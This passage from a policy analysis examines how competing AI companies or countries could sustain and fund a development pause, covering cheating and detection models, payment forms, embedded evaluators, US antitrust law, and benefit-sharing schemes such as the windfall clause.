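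Fear of a disaster can make rivals keep such a promise if they can detect cheating quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can develop AI at any speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can agree to advance no faster than safety knowledge does, and to go back to racing permanently if either breaks the agreement.

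When the danger is low, this threat is too weak to sustain any agreement to hold back. When the danger is high, restraint can last no matter how long it takes to discover cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, whether restraint lasts depends on how long a firm can hide its progress, because that is how long it can build a lead before its rival reacts.

The limit is sensitive to the danger. The following figures use the profit assumptions from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, with a constant rate of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety:

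| Rate of disaster per unit of time | Longest hidden progress that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.27 units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The units of time are arbitrary, but raising the danger by a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.9, more than doubles how long progress can stay hidden. A race is still possible even when restraint is possible, because neither firm wants to slow down if it expects the other not to.

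Gan asks a similar question about two countries and includes the cost of monitoring. In the example, a pause that both keep is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If the rival discovers a secret advance in time, it starts racing again and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of discovery, *q*, satisfies

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5,

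so *q* must be at least 32%. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which is a worrying level of protection if one success could be disastrous.

Gan's main finding is that inspectors have less time to detect a secret advance as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so the later a follower secretly resumed work, the faster it could reach the leader's frozen position. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

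The two countries can make up for the shorter time with more intensive monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's example, they reach this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment to match each other's safety research extends it to 25.5 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not work even at the start.

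The division of the gains affects this limit too. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 at the end of the period, provided both have kept the agreement. The follower then has more to lose by cheating, and by Gan's equations the agreement would still hold after 24 months. But a payment of 0.3 would be too much, because deterring the leader from cheating would then take more monitoring than the leader was willing to pay for.

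These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the values of survival and strategic control without evidence. The example also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would get ahead for a while, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first if it restarted on schedule after 36 months. If the first to reach that milestone took the whole prize, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

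### Comparing the forms of payment

The main forms of payment leave different parties with an opportunity to cheat:

| Form | How the payer can cheat | How the recipient can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum at the start | It has already paid | Resume racing once the money arrives |
| Instalments | Stop paying when the recipient can no longer catch up | Resume racing after any payment |
| Cross-held equity | Move profits elsewhere after winning | Race in secret and keep the shares |
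| Technology sharing | Hold back the most useful discoveries | Use the discoveries to race |
| Computing quotas | Withdraw access or build undeclared data centres | Train new models with chips meant for customers |

Companies could reduce the risk of a lump sum by putting it in escrow with a third party, who releases the money if the recipient keeps its promise. But as Forethought points out, escrow can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. It can secure a payment from current revenue, but not a share of the future gains from winning the race.

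Cross-held equity also weakens the incentive to sprint. If each of two companies gives the other a fraction *h* of its shares, the winner keeps 1 − *h* of the prize and the loser gets *h*, so the difference between winning and losing falls from the whole prize to 1 − 2*h* of it. With holdings of 10%, an extra step at 8–8 is worth $20 billion instead of $25 billion, and with holdings of 50% it is worth nothing. The shares are most valuable after someone has won, but that is also when the winner has most reason to move the new business into a company in which the loser holds no shares. Courts can often stop companies from doing this, provided competition law allows the holdings in the first place, but no court could be relied on to stop a state.

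Access to another country's AI is even easier to withdraw. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that a country that had planned around such access could end up more vulnerable than before. Data centres on its own territory would be safer for the recipient, but also more useful if it decided to cheat.

An advantage of computing quotas is that both sides can check them while the agreement is running. Quotas could also slow Gan's clock, which runs because computing power keeps growing. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations before these become decisive. This works only if each can see the other's resources, no single violation can give either side a decisive advantage, and both care enough about future cooperation. An advance in algorithms could undermine the second condition even if neither side exceeded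 its quota of chips.

### What embedded evaluators can verify

Several of these arrangements depend on outsiders having access to an AI company's internal work. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

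With enough access, evaluators can test unreleased models, read training records, interview employees and check how a company uses its chips. This should make it much harder to hide a large training run or exaggerate progress before a cut-off date. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed rules, evaluators could also check that a company uses a minimum share of its computing power to serve customers. The company would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since it could otherwise use its customers to continue its research.

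Evaluators would find it harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because much of the work improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power they reserve for safety. A company that used this reserve to improve its models would supply all the computing power, but its competitors would benefit too.

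Evaluators at one company also can't see work in its undeclared data centres, or at partners they have no right to visit. Even with full access, they can't measure every quantity. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up is 1.1 to 2.9 times. If that range applied to the leader in the two-company example, and an otherwise equally fast rival had not sped up at all, the leader's share would be anywhere from 84% to 98%.

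The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI assess safety, and neither company has asked them to divide the gains from a pause. An agreement between the companies would need the evaluators to apply the same tests at both and report violations quickly. A long delay in publishing their findings would give a company that cheats more time, which makes restraint fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Reporting the companies' positions could make them race harder. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that rivals who learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close. Two companies that learned they were level at 8–8 would each know that one more step was worth a quarter of the pot. It would therefore be safer to set the cut-off date before the evaluators report who is ahead.

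## Whether rivals may lawfully share the gains, and what others are owed

Pascal's gamblers could divide their 64 pistoles however they liked, because the division affected nobody outside the game. AI companies have customers, who are usually worse off when competitors agree to hold back. A deal to share the gains from a pause could therefore be illegal even if every developer were happy with its share.

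### Pauses and payments under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and limits on output, are normally illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't argue that they had a good reason. Customers who overpaid can sue for three times their loss.

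A pause looks very much like a limit on output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk depends on how the companies design it. A company that stops by itself has agreed to nothing, so Section 1 doesn't apply. The riskiest design is a formal pact in which all the companies promise to stop. A design with intermediate risk would have each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Notification, verification and penalties for leaving make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

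Safety may not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. The Court saw this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. Few company lawyers would want to spend years in litigation to settle the question.

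Payments make a pause harder to defend, because a company that is paid to stop makes money by not competing. Whoever pays it will want to earn the money back, probably from customers. If the company stopped without compensation, it would give up sales, which would be some evidence that it was worried about safety.

The Supreme Court decided a simple case of this kind, *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia*, in 1990. Two companies sold preparation courses for Georgia's bar exam. One left the state in return for $100 per student and 40% of revenue above $350. The price of the remaining course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. An AI leader that paid its rival 18.75% of the prize to stop, and then carried on alone, would be making a similar deal.

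OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project, without asking for money. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which depends on the other project's remaining distance and not on its lead. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help. Once the two worked out the details, they might have an illegal agreement to limit output.

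### The September 2026 lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under Section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs are seeking triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

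Prices have not gone up, but the plaintiffs argue that customers are getting less for the same money. A subscription buys access to a company's best models and to the improvements it keeps releasing. If a $20-a-month subscription would have been worth $20 with normal progress but is worth only $18 after an agreed slowdown, the subscriber in effect overpays by $2 each month. The plaintiffs call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede that the effect on products has not shown up yet, because the alleged agreement was only days old and development takes months.

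The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual for a conspiracy case because it consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

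The plaintiffs also quote Amodei's promise that companies would keep their commercial advantage. A customer can hear that as a promise that nobody will use the slowdown to compete harder. A written formula for sharing the gains would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Nor do they claim that the safety concerns are fake. If Anthropic really decided on its November delay alone, it is the kind of slowdown they accept.

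No court has ruled on the allegations. As of October 3, the companies had received the complaint but had not responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

### Ways to get permission

Amodei suggested that the government mediate between the companies, or at least issue a waiver for some safety conversations. Such a waiver would help them compare test results and discuss dangers, but it would not obviously allow them to agree on a pause, let alone pay each other.

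Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a *business review*, in which it gives its view of a specific plan. Felstead considers this more onerous than relying on general guidelines, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. A favorable review would reassure the companies about federal prosecution, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

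Congress could give firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already puts qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary restrictions tied to specific dangers. Another model is a 2015 law that exempts sharing information about cyberattacks from antitrust rules.

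A law requiring developers to stop at a given level of capability would be simpler. It would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But the companies would still need an agreement to pay each other, unless Congress set the payments too. None of these American measures would protect them from competition authorities in Europe, where they also sell their products.

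An exemption faces strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one, because they could collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that would stop companies from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. An exemption that let companies divide the gains would be hard to reconcile with such conditions, because ordinary colluders also share profits.

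### Paying a rival to stay out of the market

The closest legal parallel is the settlement of drug patent lawsuits. A company with a patented drug sues a rival that wants to sell a cheaper copy, and the rival argues that the patent is invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe. If they settle before the court decides, they, like Pascal's gamblers, have stopped a contest that either could have won.

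*FTC v. Actavis*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013, concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Its maker, Solvay, settled with several challengers, including Actavis, which agreed to stay out of the market until 65 months before the patent expired and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies described the money as payment for services, but the FTC argued that Solvay was paying Actavis not to compete.

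A lower court had dismissed the case because the settlement kept Actavis out for no longer than a valid patent would have. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to three, because the patent might not have been valid. A large payment with no good explanation suggests that the patent holder had doubts about the patent and paid to avoid the risk of competition. The Court did not make such payments automatically illegal, but told lower courts to judge them under the rule of reason. It also noted that a patent holder can settle without paying, by letting the challenger enter the market before the patent expires.

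A developer that paid a rival to leave an AI race would probably be in a weaker legal position than Solvay. A patent holder may have a legal right to exclude a challenger, but being two steps from the milestone gives a company no right to keep others from reaching it. Under the distance rule, the contract would also show exactly how much competition the leader had paid to remove, such as $18.75 billion for a rival's 18.75% chance of winning a $100 billion prize.

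### Shapiro's test

In *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements* (2003), the economist Carl Shapiro proposed that a settlement should leave consumers at least as well off as they could expect to be if the companies continued the lawsuit. In his view, consumers are entitled to the average amount of competition that the litigation would have produced.

Suppose a patent has ten years left and the holder has a 60% chance of winning in court. Without competition, the holder earns $100 million a year. With competition, each company earns $30 million and consumers save $60 million. Leaving out legal costs and interest, the possible outcomes are worth these amounts over ten years, in millions of dollars:

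| Outcome | Patent holder | Challenger | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the court decide (expected values) | 720 | 120 | 240 |
| Challenger enters after six years, no payment | 720 | 120 | 240 |
| Challenger stays out and receives $200 million | 800 | 200 | 0 |

The second settlement satisfies both companies but fails Shapiro's test because consumers lose $240 million. The companies together gain $160 million, which they split equally, as in Nash's solution. The FTC's 2010 study of real settlements, *Pay-for-Delay*, found that those with payments kept cheaper drugs off the market nearly 17 months longer on average than those without.

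The first settlement applies the distance rule to time. The holder, with a 60% chance of winning, gets six of the ten remaining years to itself, and the challenger, with a 40% chance, can compete during the other four. Unlike the distance rule, Shapiro's test also protects consumers, who have no chance of winning and take no part in the negotiations.

We can also apply Shapiro's test to an AI pause. Suppose the milestone would be worth $200 billion to customers, and racing has a 20% chance of ruining it for everyone. Racing is then worth an expected $160 billion to them. A five-year pause followed by a safe finish is worth about $157 billion to them at 5% interest, so the pause narrowly fails the test. If a disaster would also cost them $100 billion directly, the expected value of racing falls to $140 billion and the pause passes.

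A judge who followed the engineers' case might refuse to count the danger. The judge would then compare $157 billion with $200 billion, and every delay would look harmful. The test also assumes that the companies would compete as much after the pause as before it. If they finished the work in a joint company and charged monopoly prices, customers could lose even though the pause had made everyone safer.

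### Smaller developers

Shapiro's test protects customers but not companies outside the deal. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics worry a slowdown could consolidate the leading companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

Suppose a startup has completed four of the ten steps when the leading companies stop at eight and six. If all three are equally fast, the startup has a 3.6% chance of finishing first. The distance rule would give it $3.6 billion of a $100 billion pot, compared with $22.2 billion under the lead rule. If the two larger companies split the whole pot and persuade the government to freeze the startup too, it loses its chance of finishing first and receives nothing. If the government doesn't freeze it, the startup can continue to the milestone unopposed. The larger companies therefore have both a good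 safety reason and a selfish reason to want a pause that binds everyone.

The damage to smaller companies also depends on the kind of cap. A freeze at present positions would hold the startup at four steps, but a common ceiling at eight would let it catch up. That would be good for customers as long as several companies could safely reach that level.

A company that doesn't exist yet gets no share under either rule, because it has no position to measure. The European carbon market dealt with a similar problem by reserving some free permits for new plants. Negotiators of an AI pause could reserve computing capacity for new developers, but existing developers would have to accept smaller quotas.

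Smaller developers may not be present when the terms are discussed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety cooperation, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper also suggests pooling computing power for safety tests, which would help smaller labs. That would lower their cost of complying with a pause but would not compensate them for a lost chance to compete.

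### Other countries and the public

Most countries have no developer near the frontier, so their share under the distance rule is zero. Some of them could still obstruct an agreement. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines needed to make them. If a pause between two developers would create a $20 billion surplus but could not work without Dutch export controls, an equal three-way split would give the Netherlands about $6.7 billion. A country with no such leverage would get nothing, even if an AI disaster would affect it just as badly.

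Pascal's gamblers entered their game voluntarily, but the public has not agreed to an AI race. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, the two companies together can expect to earn $80 billion by racing. If a disaster would cost everyone else $500 billion, the race also imposes an expected cost of $100 billion on them. If the companies had to pay that cost, they would expect to lose $20 billion by racing, so they would have little ground for demanding compensation to stop.

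This is a serious objection to both the distance rule and Nash's solution, because both start from what developers could get by racing. Part of that value may exist only because developers don't pay for the danger they create. Charging them after a disaster would probably be impossible, so a government would have to require insurance or collect the money beforehand. The calculation should also include what the public would gain from a successful race, such as earlier treatments for disease. A company might fairly claim compensation for giving up a safe chance of success, but has a much weaker claim to payment for not endangering others.

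### Taking a share before the developers divide the rest

Outsiders could receive a fixed part of the prize before the developers divide the rest. The most they can receive depends on whether the developers would also owe them a share if the race continued. If outsiders are paid only when there is a deal, they can get at most $20 billion in the example with a 20% risk, because the developers need $80 billion to do as well as they would by racing. If the developers owe outsiders 10% of the prize in either case, racing becomes less valuable too. The developers then have $90 billion to divide after a deal, and splitting the surplus equally still gives the leader 75% of that $90 billion.

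*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2025 paper, describes three things that other countries might receive. Each would come from a different part of the pot:

- **Resources for building AI, such as computing power and data.** If 10% of the developers' computing capacity went to other countries, the leader's 81.25% of the remainder would be about 73% of the original total.
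- **Access to AI systems.** This would use some of the developers' chips. Free access for people who couldn't have paid would cost developers few sales, while free access for rich countries could cost them a great deal.
- **A share of the financial proceeds.** This comes directly out of revenue or profit.

The best-known plan for sharing proceeds is the *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2020 report of that name. AI companies would promise now to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they later made. Making the promise costs little because such profits are unlikely and far off. In one of the report's illustrations, a company gives away none of its annual profits below 0.1% of world economic output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

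With world output at about $120 trillion a year, the first threshold is $120 billion. Under the clause, the two companies would therefore owe nothing on their $100 billion pot, even if they earned it all in one year. A company with an annual profit of $2 trillion would owe 1% of the $1.08 trillion between the first two thresholds and 20% of the $800 billion above the second, or about $171 billion altogether.

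Dividing the gains between developers could greatly reduce this contribution, because the rates rise with each company's profit. If two companies split the $2 trillion by the distance rule, 81.25% to 18.75%, they would owe about $98 billion in total. If they split it equally, neither would reach the 20% rate, and they would owe less than $18 billion in total. To prevent this, the clause would have to apply to their combined profit before they divide it.
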